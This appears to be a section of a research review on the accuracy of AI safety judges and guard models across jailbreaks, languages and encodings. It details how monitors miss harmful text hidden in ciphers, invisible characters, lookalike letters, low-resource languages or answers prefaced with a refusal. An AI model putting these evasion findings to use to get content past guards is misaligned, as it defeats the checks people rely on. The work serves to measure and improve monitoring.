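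Researchers could separate these causes by writing each hidden phrase in plain Chinese, keeping the question visible, and giving the guard both versions. If it flagged only the plain version, the form would be responsible. If it flagged neither, the guard's policy would be the more likely reason. The first result still wouldn't show whether the guard had failed to detect the acrostic's message or had detected it without flagging the text, which is easier to study by examining the model's internals.

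### How judge errors distort attack success rates

If a is the true share of harmful answers in a jailbreak study, r the safety judge's recall and f its false positive rate, the measured share will on average be

m = r·a + f·(1 − a).

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use this formula to show how two equally unsafe systems can get different scores. Suppose each system gives harmful answers half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both. If the judge has a recall of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% on the first system's answers, it will measure a harmful answer rate of 46%. With a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 30% on the second system's answers, it will measure 60%. The second system looks much worse only because the judge makes different mistakes on its answers.

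The guards in C-SafeQA would produce even larger differences. About 20% of the answers to transformed requests were unsafe according to the benchmark's labels. WildGuard's verdicts would put the figure at about 7%, Llama Guard's at 15%, YuFeng-XGuard's at 23% and PolyGuard's at 64%. YuFeng-XGuard's figure is closest to the benchmark's only because its false alarms offset its misses.

A change of tone can have the same effect. Opening every harmful answer with the refusal from the study by Zhou, Ye and colleagues would lower GPT-4o-mini's recall from 97% to 78%. If a chat model that answers half of all harmful requests opened its answers this way, its measured attack success rate would fall by about nine percentage points, which a developer could mistake for an improvement in safety.

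*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of judge can change a ranking of jailbreaks. The researchers tested eight kinds of jailbreak on three small models and scored the results in three ways. Translation into low-resource languages succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a search for refusal phrases, 62.7% according to a trained classifier, and 2.7% according to a language model that looked for specific and convincing content. Translation ranked first by the first two methods and last by the third.

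Many of the apparent successes were not harmful answers. In 31 of the 50 answers that the researchers reviewed from one model, the model had only translated the request back into English. Fictional scenarios produced a different pattern, with a success rate of 66% by the phrase search, zero by the classifier and 37.3% by the language model. The classifier may have been unable to recognise harm in narrative form, but without human labels we can't tell which judge was most accurate.

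The wording of the grading prompt also affects the judge's scores. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same answers using 12 prompts that shared a definition of harm. The measured rate of harmful answers from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Rewording a prompt without changing its structure or the judge's assigned role could move the rate by 20.1 percentage points.

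This instability was concentrated in copyright, a disputed area that made up a quarter of the test. Across the prompts, the rate varied by 39.6 points for copyright requests, by 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests, and not at all for harassment. The wording seems to have mattered most where the definition of harm left the judge room to interpret.

Estimates of how often judges are wrong vary widely. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers to harmful requests, most of which they had altered with jailbreaks. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four judges did little better than chance on average. Judges sometimes agreed on the wrong verdict, so a panel of judges is not a reliable remedy.

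But another judge had already flagged every answer in that study. This selection left out the plain refusals that judges usually get right and kept many harmless answers that the other judge had wrongly flagged. The results therefore describe difficult cases and probably understate accuracy on a complete set of answers.

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, found much higher accuracy on two other sets of human-labelled answers. The HarmBench classifier was right 88% of the time on a set that included refusals, whereas it was near chance in the study by Schwinn and colleagues. The best method, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It was right 92% of the time on that set and 95% on a second set without refusals. The second-best method checks separately whether the answer is a refusal, how specific it is and how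 convincing it is. These results fit the finding that GPT-4o-mini's judgements were steadier when it was given a narrower question, although Mu did not test restyled answers.

If researchers know a judge's recall and false positive rate, they can correct the measured rate by solving the formula for a:

a = (m − f) / (r − f).

Gao and Schwinn and colleagues recommend a simpler correction, multiplying the measured rate by the judge's precision (the share of flagged answers that are actually harmful). This corrects for false alarms but not for harmful answers the judge missed, so it would not help with a judge that overlooks harmful stories.

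The fuller correction works only if the judge's error rates were measured on answers like those in the study. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting error rates separately for each model and type of attack. For example, the HarmBench classifier had a recall of 88% and a false positive rate of 22% on the original answers, but 64% and 14% on stories. If half of a set of stories were harmful, the classifier would flag about 39% of them. Correcting this with the error rates for the original answers would give an estimate of 26%, which is further from the true 50% than the uncorrected 39%.

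## Do monitors reach the same verdict in different languages?

Many guard models are worse at recognising harmful text in other languages than in English. The gap is a few percentage points in some languages, but in others the verdicts are close to guesses. Guards that check an agent's actions can also change their verdicts when only the user's request is in another language.

### Classifying translated text

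To measure the gap, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGuard*, translated an English test set of prompts and chatbot answers into 16 other languages. In the resulting benchmark, PolyGuardPrompts, every conversation appears in all 17 languages with the same labels. They also trained a family of guard models, PolyGuard, on 1.91 million examples in these languages. Their main score is F1, which combines precision P with recall R:

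F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The best PolyGuard model scored 74.1% on chatbot answers, compared with 65.7% for Llama Guard 3. These scores are averages over 17 languages, so they don't show whether a guard is weak in some languages or in all of them. Another test in the PolyGuard paper gives a clearer comparison because it uses the same texts in English and in machine translation. MD-Judge and PolyGuard scored fairly similarly in English, at 83.0% and 87.9%, but in translation MD-Judge fell to 42.5% while PolyGuard fell only to 83.0%.

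PolyGuard's verdicts stayed steady under translation but not under other changes of form. It did worse than random guessing on the transformed Chinese requests in C-SafeQA.

In the most recent comparison on PolyGuardPrompts, from November 2026, Lenin and colleagues tested a multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 and 17 other models against the same answer labels. HaloGuard scored 83.1%, and the others scored between 46.8% and 78.1%. However, the developers generated part of HaloGuard's training data to correct errors it had made on this benchmark. Before that step it scored 64.9%, so its lead may not carry over to new text. The table shows HaloGuard's results by language.

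| Language | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.4% | 4.7% | 87.1% |
| Ten other European languages | 94.2% | 5.2% | 85.5% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 92.5% | 6.0% | 83.1% |
| Arabic | 92.6% | 6.2% | 82.7% |
| Thai | 88.0% | 10.0% | 73.9% |
| Hindi | 77.8% | 12.8% | 64.2% |

About 284 of the 1,709 conversations contain a harmful answer. HaloGuard missed roughly 13 of these in English and 63 in Hindi. It also raised more false alarms in Hindi, so it was worse at telling harmful answers from harmless ones there, not just more lenient, and a different threshold would not fix this.

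PolyGuard leaves out low-resource languages because Kumar and colleagues lacked translation models good enough to produce the data. Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, tried to cover 100 languages by training on 13. They started from XLM-R, a model pretrained on ordinary text in all 100. They translated a set of prompts into each language, averaged the model's internal representations of the prompts for each language, and grouped languages with similar averages into eight clusters. Then they trained a prompt classifier on safety data in one or two of the better-resourced languages from each cluster, expecting the training to carry over to the rest.

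Across six prompt sets, the larger version of CREST averaged 86.3% in English and between 82.6% and 86.3% in 11 low-resource languages absent from its safety training. These averages may hide a rise in false alarms, because four of the six sets contain only harmful prompts, and a classifier that flagged everything would score 100% on them. In Thai, CREST scored at least as well as in English on three of those four. But on JBB-Behaviors, which has equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, its score fell from 78.1% in English to 68.6% in Thai, close to the 66.7% that a classifier would score by flagging everything.

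The low-resource versions of these tests are also all machine translations. CREST did much worse on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a naturally collected set of harmful questions that depend on local customs. Its F1 was 56.8%, which means it caught only about 40% of the questions, since all of them are harmful. Bansal and Mishra cite this result as a sign of what training and testing on translations can miss.

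Sabadin and colleagues compared five open systems, including PolyGuard, with native speakers in 11 languages. They used public collections of hateful sentences and harmless look-alikes, and measured how consistently each system scored the hateful ones higher. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than an individual native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew with capability.

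HaloGuard's F1 was less than five points lower in Arabic than in English. HaloGuard is a different guard doing a different task, so the two results don't contradict each other. But they are a reason to doubt that a good score on translated English conversations shows how well a guard handles text originally written in Arabic. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, makes the related criticism that English tests give too favourable a picture, because every family of models it covers scored highest in English.

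Safety judges are also inconsistent across languages. Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated chatbot answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi, then compared each judge's verdicts across these languages and English. On answers to violent, criminal and similar requests, agreement ranged from 85% for GPT-4o-mini to 97% for Llama 3.3. On answers that gave advice in regulated fields such as finance, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts agreed 100% of the time, evidently because it gave every answer in this category the same verdict.

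Studies that compare how safely a chat model answers in different languages can partly check their judge by repeating the scoring with another one. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) compares models' answers in English with their answers in the language of a retrieved web page. GPT-4o put the increase in harmful answers at 7.1 percentage points, and GPT-5.5 put it at 5.4. The two judges agreed on the direction in all four languages, but they could share a weakness in a language such as Igbo.

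### Translating only the user's request

LinguaGuardBench, published by Demirkiran and Ernstberger in October 2026, tests whether the language of a user's request changes a step-level guard's verdict on the same agent action. In each of the 1,220 cases, they translated only the request and left the agent's next action and the record of what it has done so far unchanged.

The test languages were German and French, which have a great deal of text for training models, Turkish, which has less, and Swahili and Amharic, which have little. The 19 guards included large commercial models, smaller open models and four guards trained to judge agents. Not every guard ran in every language. Claude Sonnet 5 ran only in German, French and Turkish, and gpt-oss-120b did not complete the test in any of the five languages.

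The table gives each guard's error rates with the English request and the change, in percentage points, with the Turkish and Amharic ones. An asterisk marks the guards built for agents. (ShieldAgent and Safiron judge the whole record up to the action, so their error rates are not comparable with those of the other guards, but their changes are still informative.)

| Guard | False positive rate, English | Recall, English | Change in false positive rate, Turkish / Amharic | Change in recall, Turkish / Amharic |
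|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.2% | 97.7% | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7.2% | 98.8% | +0.5 / not tested | −0.4 / not tested |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 33.8% | 97.7% | +4.1 / +5.0 | +0.3 / +1.7 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 30.3% | 100% | +2.0 / +2.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 17.2% | 54.0% | −0.6 / −1.4 | −4.3 / −7.4 |
| TS-Guard 7.6B* | 7.1% | 89.2% | +2.8 / +1.8 | −3.1 / +0.3 |
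| ShieldAgent 7B* | 43.8% | 91.8% | −3.8 / −3.8 | −1.4 / +1.7 |
| Safiron 8B* | 18.3% | 41.2% | +0.2 / −0.6 | −3.4 / −3.1 |

Switching requests from English to Amharic added fewer errors for two guards than they already made in English. Nemotron Nano 9B had the largest loss of recall, 7.4 points on Amharic. It missed about 162 of the 352 unsafe actions with English requests and about 26 more with Amharic ones. Nemotron 3.5 30B wrongly blocked about 293 of the 868 safe actions with English requests and about 43 more with Amharic ones.

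Demirkiran and Ernstberger relate the type of error to the guard's size. Every statistically significant loss of recall was in a guard with fewer than 10 billion parameters, while open guards with 12 to 30 billion tended to block more safe actions. They call this only a tendency because TS-Guard, which is small, also blocked more safe actions in three of the languages.

Their data fit another explanation at least as well, which is that a guard of any size may miss an unsafe action after only a small disturbance if it barely recognises that action in English. Every guard with a significant loss of recall had caught fewer than 90% of unsafe actions in English. Small guards with high recall, such as Qwen 3.5 4B at 98.9%, had no significant loss. Setting all the guards to the same false positive rate in English before translating anything could separate the two explanations.

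The share of changed verdicts rose as the languages became rarer. The next table shows the average share, in percentage points, for small general models (under 13 billion parameters) and for guards built for agents, after subtracting each guard's noise floor.

| Guards | French | German | Turkish | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small general models | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
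| Four guards built for agents | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 6.2 |

Nemotron 3 Nano 4B accounts for much of the rise among the general models. Without it, the average rises only from about 1.0 in French to 1.9 in Amharic.

Guards built for agents changed their verdicts most often, probably because developers train and test them on English data. ShieldAgent had the highest rate in the study, changing 12.1% of its verdicts when requests were in Swahili. Some of its changes were improvements, because its English verdicts were so strict. It wrongly blocked fewer safe actions in each of the five other languages than in English, with no significant loss of recall.

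Translation changes the words as well as the language, so English rewording, which had little effect on most of these guards, serves as the control. After subtracting the noise floor, translation changed 7.7% of ShieldAgent's verdicts, more than twice as many as rewording did. For TS-Guard and Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, translation changed 3.4% and 3.9%, compared with 1.4% for rewording in both. Every guard that reacted clearly to translation reacted less to rewording, so new wording alone does not explain the effect of language. Wording could still matter in particular cases, as when polite, wordy English requests lowered Nemotron 3 Nano 4B's false positive rate by 4.8 points, a bigger shift than any translation caused.

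With only 58 requests and one translation of each per language, a single sentence can have a large effect on a result, as the question about Paris hotels did for TS-Guard. Another Turkish request, a numbered list of tasks, raised the share of actions that Gemma 4 26B blocked from 62% to 97%. The guard already blocked every unsafe action in English, so the roughly 24 additional blocked actions were all safe. They account for nearly all of Gemma's increase of about 25 false positives in Turkish, and another translation of the request might have given a different result.

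Such cases make comparisons between individual languages less reliable. They may also explain why Nemotron 3.5 30B blocked safe actions 4.7 points more often in German but only 0.1 points more often in French. Long lists of tasks caused large changes across several guards and languages, so the researchers suggest testing guards on translated requests that contain such lists.

Translation quality is a further uncertainty for Swahili and Amharic. Gemini 3.8 Flash produced all the translations. People checked the German, French and Turkish versions, while the researchers relied on back-translation and two other models to check the Swahili and Amharic ones. Both models accepted 57 of the 58 Swahili requests, but they accepted only 51 and 55 of the Amharic ones before repairs. Some of the extra changes in Amharic could still come from translation errors that these checks missed.

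### When an unchanged verdict shows little

Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most accurate guard in English, and its error rates stayed the same when the request was translated into any of the five languages. Demirkiran and Ernstberger then removed the request, and all 3,660 verdicts (1,220 actions over three runs) matched those it had given with the English request. Its stable error rates therefore don't show that it understood the translations, because its verdicts didn't depend on the request.

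The monitor's steady verdicts therefore don't show that it understood Amharic. On this benchmark, it didn't need to understand the request in any language, because the rest of the record contained enough information. In 60% of the cases, the agent's notes and history repeated at least 60% of the request's content words, though word-for-word copies appeared in only three cases.

The result shows only that the request made no difference to Gemini's verdicts here, not that Gemini always ignores requests. In other situations, the verdict should depend on the request. For example, deleting a folder is safe if the user asked for that and unsafe if the user asked only for a list of the files. A guard that ignored the request would give both deletions the same verdict and so get one of them wrong. A better test would pair the same action with two requests, one that makes it safe and one that makes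 it unsafe, then translate both requests. A guard would pass only if it told the two cases apart in every language.

This also limits the finding that the most advanced models hardly change their verdicts. Claude Sonnet 5's rate of changed verdicts was at most 1.1 percentage points above its noise floor, but it was tested only in German, French and Turkish. Gemini was the only such model tested in Swahili and Amharic. The study therefore does not show how a leading model that does use the request would handle it in a low-resource language.

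### Why verdicts differ between languages

Lack of training data could affect a monitor in two ways. The underlying model may read the language poorly, or it may read the language well but have had no safety training in it. *HaloGuard 1.0* emphasises missing safety training, arguing that a guard can reason in a language without ever having been trained to separate safe from unsafe content in it.

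Results from CREST suggest that a monitor does not always need safety training in a language to work well in it. A classifier that Bansal and Mishra trained only on Hindi safety data averaged 86.1% on Sindhi, a related language, while one trained on Sindhi itself averaged 85.6%. However, HaloGuard 2.0 was much weaker in Hindi than in English despite being trained on Hindi safety data. The model is very small, with 0.8 billion parameters, so its general ability in Hindi may be weaker, but Lenin and colleagues did not test this.

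There is more direct evidence that models understand some languages less well than others. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) compares models' answers to the same questions about the same passages, changing only the language of the passage. Across 16 languages, models tended to lose more comprehension in those with fewer resources (a correlation of −0.59 between loss and resource level). That correlation leaves much of the variation unexplained, and the study did not test monitors. The rise in changed verdicts from French to Amharic fits the same pattern, but five languages are too few to establish it.

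In LinguaGuardBench, the effect of script is hard to separate from the effect of limited training data, because Amharic is both a low-resource language and the only one of the five not written in Latin letters. *BanglaShield* (2026) isolates script better by comparing Bangla prompts written in Bangla script with Bangla prompts written in Latin letters. Six language models used as classifiers labelled 47.0% of the unsafe prompts as safe in Bangla script and 63.4% in Latin letters. Mixing Bangla with another language had a smaller effect than changing the script. The models wrongly flagged only 0.8% of safe prompts, so measuring false alarms alone would not have revealed how many unsafe prompts they missed.

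Switching to Latin letters did not help, which suggests that an unfamiliar alphabet was not the main problem. The models had probably seen less Bangla written that way. CREST's results also suggest that the alphabet alone does not explain performance. Its lowest average among the 11 unseen languages was for Icelandic, which uses Latin letters, and it did better in Georgian and Sinhala, which have their own scripts. Bansal and Mishra suggest that Icelandic's complex word forms explain the low score, because XLM-R breaks them into many small fragments.

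Translation errors can change a text's meaning and make a monitor look inconsistent, but they probably don't explain most of the differences between languages. Kumar and colleagues had three people rate each of 50 translations per language. The Hindi translations received the highest average rating of all 16 languages, even though Hindi was HaloGuard's weakest language by far. The majority safety label for the English text nearly always matched the label for its translation, although the same people labelled both, which could have encouraged matching answers. Zhang, Patel and colleagues similarly found that translation quality explained very little of the variation in refusals.

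When only part of what a guard reads is in another language, its verdict may change for two further reasons. The guard may treat a foreign-language request as suspicious in itself, or it may react to a mismatch between the translated request and the agent's notes, which still repeat the request in English. To look for a mismatch effect, Demirkiran and Ernstberger separated cases where the record repeated most of the request from cases where it did not. They had expected more changed verdicts in the second group, because the guard would depend more on the request there.

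For several guards, however, translation changed more verdicts when the record repeated the request than when it did not. After subtracting the noise floor, the figures were 4.1% and 2.4% for TS-Guard, and 1.2% and 0.3% for Claude Sonnet 5. A reaction to mismatched text would produce this pattern. English rewording had the same effect in both guards, so the mismatch may not need to involve a foreign language.

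Guards that tended to block more safe actions changed their verdicts more often when the record did not repeat the request. Nemotron 3.5 30B changed its verdict in 2.8% of cases without repetition and 1.8% with it. Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest that these guards treat a foreign-language request as suspicious when nothing else in the record shows what the user wanted. But a general suspicion of foreign text does not fit all the results, because Nemotron blocked hardly any more safe actions in French and slightly fewer in Swahili.

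The evidence for both explanations is indirect. The researchers did not control which records repeated the request, and those that did tend to come later in a task, when the guard also has more text to read. Translating the agent's notes along with the request would be a stronger test. If the extra changes come from a language mismatch between the request and the notes, they should mostly disappear. If the guards are instead more likely to block foreign-language text in general, they should block even more.

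## When encoded text gets through, did the monitor fail to read it or fail to act on it?

A guard that passes a harmful request in cipher may have been unable to read it, or may have recovered the harmful content and still returned "safe". Nobody has established which of these happens with genuine ciphers. The best evidence that guards sometimes recover harmful content and then pass it is weak, and it comes from text that was much more lightly disguised.

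The two failures need different remedies. A guard that cannot read a cipher won't improve with more examples of correct verdicts, because it has no information about the content. It needs a more capable underlying model, or another program has to decode the text first. If a guard recovers the content but passes it anyway, further safety training or a different threshold could correct its verdict. An attack success rate counts both failures together, so a developer can't tell from it which remedy to try.

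### Comparing a guard's verdict with its internal state

In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang and colleagues tried to separate failures to read altered text from failures to act on it in Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. They used 200 matched requests, half of them harmful, and 19 alterations. Twelve are ciphers and encodings, such as Base64 and Morse code. Two reverse the order of the letters or words, and five change the characters, for example by inserting invisible ones between letters.

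The method has four steps:

1. Give the guard all 200 requests in plain English and record its activations, the lists of numbers that each of its 32 layers passes to the next.
2. Train a probe on these activations to separate harmful requests from harmless ones.
3. Give the guard the same requests in an altered form and apply the probe without retraining it.
4. Record the guard's verdict on each altered request from the same run.

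The third step matters because a probe retrained on ciphered text could pick up any difference between the two sets of ciphered strings. A probe trained only on plain text should work on a cipher only if the guard's internal state is similar for the ciphered and plain versions of a request. Combining the probe's result with the guard's verdict gives four possible outcomes.

| | Guard flags the request | Guard passes the request |
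|---|---|---|
| **Probe recovers the harmful content** | The guard may have judged the content | Apparent failure to act |
| **Probe does not recover it** | The guard may have reacted to the format | Apparent failure to read |

The verdicts are informative even without the probe. The published rates imply that Llama Guard flagged 98 of the 100 plain-English harmful requests and WildGuard flagged 99. The next table shows how many they flagged after each alteration.

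| Alteration | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve ciphers and encodings | 0 to 2 | 0 |
| Letters in reverse order | 0 | 0 |
| Words in reverse order | 65 | 73 |
| Lookalike letters from other alphabets | 92 | 75 |
| Invisible characters between the letters | 83 | 71 |
| Full-width letters, as in East Asian typesetting | 85 | 0 |
| Extra marks similar to accents | 79 | 25 |
| Text made entirely of invisible characters | 0 | 0 |

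Llama Guard and WildGuard did not flag the ciphers, so neither flags text just because it looks encoded. InjecGuard, by contrast, flagged every encoded request in the study by Xin and colleagues. The first two guards differed on full-width letters, which a person can read easily. Llama Guard flagged 85 of the harmful requests written this way and 53 of the harmless ones, while WildGuard flagged none of the harmful ones.

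### How the controls shrank the result

The first analysis seemed to show that the monitors often read the harmful content but failed to act on it. Under a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet, the probe found harmful content in 77 of the 100 harmful requests, yet Llama Guard flagged none of them. WildGuard's results were similar under three ciphers.

But the model Meta built Llama Guard from could not decode any of these requests when the researchers asked it to. Unless the guard can decode text that its base model can't, the probe must have responded to something other than the content. Zhang and colleagues warn that a high probe reading with no flagged requests is typical of a false result, and is also the result a researcher would most like to publish.

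They therefore applied a series of checks. The table shows how many of the 19 alterations passed each check and all the previous ones.

| Check | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Probe beats shuffled labels | 17 | 12 |
| Probe beats labels shuffled among texts of similar length | 6 | 7 |
| Probe does better than on text that the base model cannot decode | 4 | 4 |
| Probe works on requests absent from its training | 3 | 4 |
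| Guard flags more altered harmful requests than plain harmless ones in the same wrapper | 3 | 3 |

The third check uses the alterations that each guard's base model never decoded, 12 for Llama Guard and 14 for WildGuard. The researchers averaged the probe's apparent performance on these and added two standard deviations. Any other alteration passed only if the probe scored above that figure on it. This check removed the shifted-letter cipher, which had passed the length check.

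The fourth check tests whether the probe had memorised the requests. It had been trained on all 200 requests in plain English and tested on the same 200 in altered form, so it could have matched a familiar request without detecting that it was harmful. For this check, the researchers trained the probe on half of the requests, tested it on the other half, and averaged the results over 200 random splits.

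The probe's score was how often it rated a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 50%. Its best score fell from 98.5% to 84.5% when it could no longer rely on memory. Full-width letters failed this check in Llama Guard.

Three alterations remained for each guard. One reverses the order of the words but leaves each word readable, so Zhang and colleagues treat it as a control. For another, which uses lookalike letters, Llama Guard recovered but passed an estimated 3 harmful requests per 100 and WildGuard an estimated 4, but both ranges across the splits include zero.

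The remaining case is invisible characters between the letters. Llama Guard apparently recovered the text of 8 in every 100 harmful requests but still passed them (range 2 to 16 across the splits). For WildGuard, the figure was 7 (range 2 to 14). Without the memory check, the figures would have been 17 for Llama Guard and 23 for WildGuard.

Zhang and colleagues regard 8 and 7 as lower bounds, because a probe that cannot rely on memory tends to undercount such cases. But their threshold also produces false positives. A request counts as recovered if the probe scores it above 75% of the harmless requests in the same form, so a quarter of the harmless requests would also count.

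The probe recovered 8 of the 17 harmful requests with invisible characters that Llama Guard passed, and 7 of the 29 that WildGuard passed. If the probe couldn't distinguish these requests from harmless ones, it would still count about 4 and 7 of them as recovered. False positives alone could therefore explain the WildGuard result. The Llama Guard result is about twice the expected number, so the probe may have detected some of those requests as harmful, though the range across splits includes 4.

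The probe scored about 77% on this alteration in both guards, so harmful content is evidently recoverable from many of the requests. But the guards may have flagged most of those requests.

### What a probe cannot show

The probe found no reliable signal for the ciphers, and Zhang and colleagues classify them as unmeasured rather than as failures to read. Their probe is linear, meaning that it adds up the activations with fixed weights. It would miss content that the guard stores in a more complicated form, spreads over several tokens or holds somewhere the probe doesn't examine.

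For many ciphers, the guards more likely failed to read the text than failed to act on it, because their base models couldn't decode most of the altered text. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers tested whether the base model could write out the request, not whether the guard had recovered enough of it to recognise harm. They couldn't run the same test on the guards, whose fixed prompt format allows only a classification.

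Karne used a similar readout of harmfulness inside Llama Guard 3, and it closely matched the guard's own verdicts. Among requests that the answering model had refused, the readout flagged 23% and the guard flagged 26%. Inside Qwen3Guard, however, the readout flagged about 14 percentage points fewer requests than the guard did, so the guard was evidently using information that the readout missed.

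In some cases, a monitor's failure to read is unavoidable. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that some models can be prompted into harmful answers without detection by any filter that runs much faster than the model, because such a filter can't distinguish the prompts from innocent ones. Fairoze and colleagues (2026) showed that this limit affects filters in commercial use.

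A positive probe reading is limited in a different way, because it shows that information about harm is present in the guard's activations but not that the guard's verdict depends on it. To find out whether the guard uses the information, a researcher would have to change it and see whether the verdict changes. Zhang and colleagues name this as the next experiment but did not run it.

Some evidence suggests that guard models leave useful information unused. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM Safety From Within* that existing guard models base their verdicts only on their final layer and overlook signals of harm in earlier ones. Their detector, SIREN, combines signals from several layers and outperformed leading open guard models on several benchmarks while training only 1/250 as many parameters. But they did not test encoded text, so the result doesn't show that earlier layers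 represent the meaning of enciphered text.

### The causal test in answering models

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) ran the missing experiment on chat models' refusals, using languages instead of ciphers. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, they tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in low-resource ones.

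The researchers first averaged a model's activations over harmful requests (μ_H) and over harmless ones (μ_N) in ten high-resource languages. The difference between the averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction

v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖,

and a request with activations h gets the harmfulness score s = h · v. They could then remove the direction from the activations, by replacing h with h − (h · v)v, or strengthen it, by replacing h with h + λv for some positive λ.

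Removing the direction cut the refusal rate for harmful requests in high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen 2.5 and below 15% in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Adding it made the models refuse many of the harmful requests in low-resource languages that they had previously failed to refuse. The direction therefore affects whether these models refuse, which a probe alone could not have shown.

The same direction also separated harmful from harmless requests in low-resource languages, usually ranking more than 85% of pairs correctly. But harmful requests in these languages scored lower than those in high-resource languages, so fewer scored high enough for the models to refuse. Aziz and colleagues conclude that in many of the failures, the models represent the harm at least partly but don't act on it.

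If that is right, a small correction should help. They trained a classifier on the activations, adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language, and used it to decide when to add or remove the direction. Refusals of harmful requests rose to 67.2%, and refusals of harmless ones rose from 9.8% to 12.7%.

The remaining failures differed by model. In Gemma, the classifier had labelled 94% of the unrefused harmful requests as harmless. In Qwen, it had labelled 68% of such requests as harmful, but the model still did not refuse them after the researchers added the direction. More accurate detection could therefore fix most of Gemma's remaining failures but not most of Qwen's.

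### Harder harmless examples

This conclusion depends on which harmless requests the researchers used. If they differ plainly from the harmful ones, a probe can separate the two sets by topic or phrasing. To test this, Balani and Panda (*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, 2026) trained probes on English requests and tested them in nine other languages with two kinds of harmless example. The easy examples were ordinary instructions, and the hard ones came from XSTest. That dataset contains 250 safe prompts with alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts that use similar words.

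The table shows how often the probes ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one in English and five of the other languages. The two models are Qwen 2.5 and Aya Expanse, which was built for multilingual use.

| Language | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| French | 100.0% | 99.3% | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| Hindi | 100.0% | 93.1% | 99.9% | 98.0% |
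| Telugu | 99.8% | 79.1% | 97.7% | 80.4% |
| Swahili | 99.1% | 78.6% | 98.3% | 76.7% |
| Amharic | 97.7% | 56.1% | 91.2% | 54.7% |

The probes work almost as well in Amharic as in English on easy examples, but on hard ones they perform close to chance in Amharic and are much weaker in Swahili and Telugu. Balani and Panda conclude that the models represent harm less well in low-resource languages, and that correcting a threshold can recover some refusals even when the signal is weak.

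Translation errors could explain part of the drop. Many of the safe XSTest prompts depend on a word with two meanings, and a translation that keeps only the violent meaning would make the prompt harmful. Balani and Panda used back-translation to measure how closely the translated prompts matched the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored about the same, but the probe's loss in Telugu was at least five times as large as in the other two, so translation quality, as measured this way, doesn't explain the difference. But the measure counts shared strings of letters and could miss a single word that changes the correct verdict.

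Resource level still predicted the drop after the researchers controlled for translation quality, but not after they also controlled for how many tokens a model splits each word into. With only nine languages, they could not separate these effects.

The study also lacks the memory check that Zhang and colleagues used. The probe trained on every English prompt, and the tests in other languages used translations of those same prompts. Its near-perfect scores in French may therefore come partly from matching the translations to prompts in its training data. Some of the drop in Amharic could come from losing this advantage, since the probe can't match a translation to its original if the model doesn't capture the translation's meaning.

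The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Aziz and colleagues show that some information about harm is present, and Balani and Panda show that this information may be too crude to tell a dangerous request from one that merely sounds dangerous. In low-resource languages, models may therefore both partly fail to read harm and fail to act on what they do read. Neither study tested guard models, so both are indirect evidence about why the guards in the previous section did worse in some languages.

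### How far languages and ciphers share a representation

Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, built a monitor on the assumption that a model represents the same sentence similarly in different languages. For each layer of Llama 3.3, they compared the activations for English sentences eᵢ with those for translations lᵢ and calculated

U = average similarity of eᵢ and lᵢ − average similarity of eᵢ and lⱼ (where i ≠ j).

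A high value means that a sentence resembles its own translation more than it resembles the translations of other sentences. The value peaked at layer 57 of 81, where the researchers trained a small classifier to detect harmful prompts.

On four tests of toxic text, the classifier averaged 73.4% accuracy when it used layer 57 and 59.1% when it used the last layer. At every layer, English was much less similar to the ciphers than to other natural languages, so the assumption that makes the method work for translation holds less well for ciphers.

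OmniGuard's accuracy averaged 86.2% over 53 natural languages and 73.1% over 20 ciphers. On the ciphers, Llama Guard 3 scored 24.7% and WildGuard 16.5%. But OmniGuard was trained on eight of the 20 ciphers, and several of the other 12 only shift the alphabet by a different number of letters.

The accuracy figures are also misleading because most of the test prompts are harmful. One classifier in the comparison flagged almost nothing and scored about 0% on five of the seven translated test sets and about 50% on the other two, so a classifier that flagged everything would average about 86% on the seven sets. OmniGuard's 73.1% on ciphers is below that, so it is not evidence that the classifier can distinguish harmful ciphered text from harmless. A strict version of AegisGuard, another guard model, scored 83.2% on the ciphers, probably by flagging most prompts.

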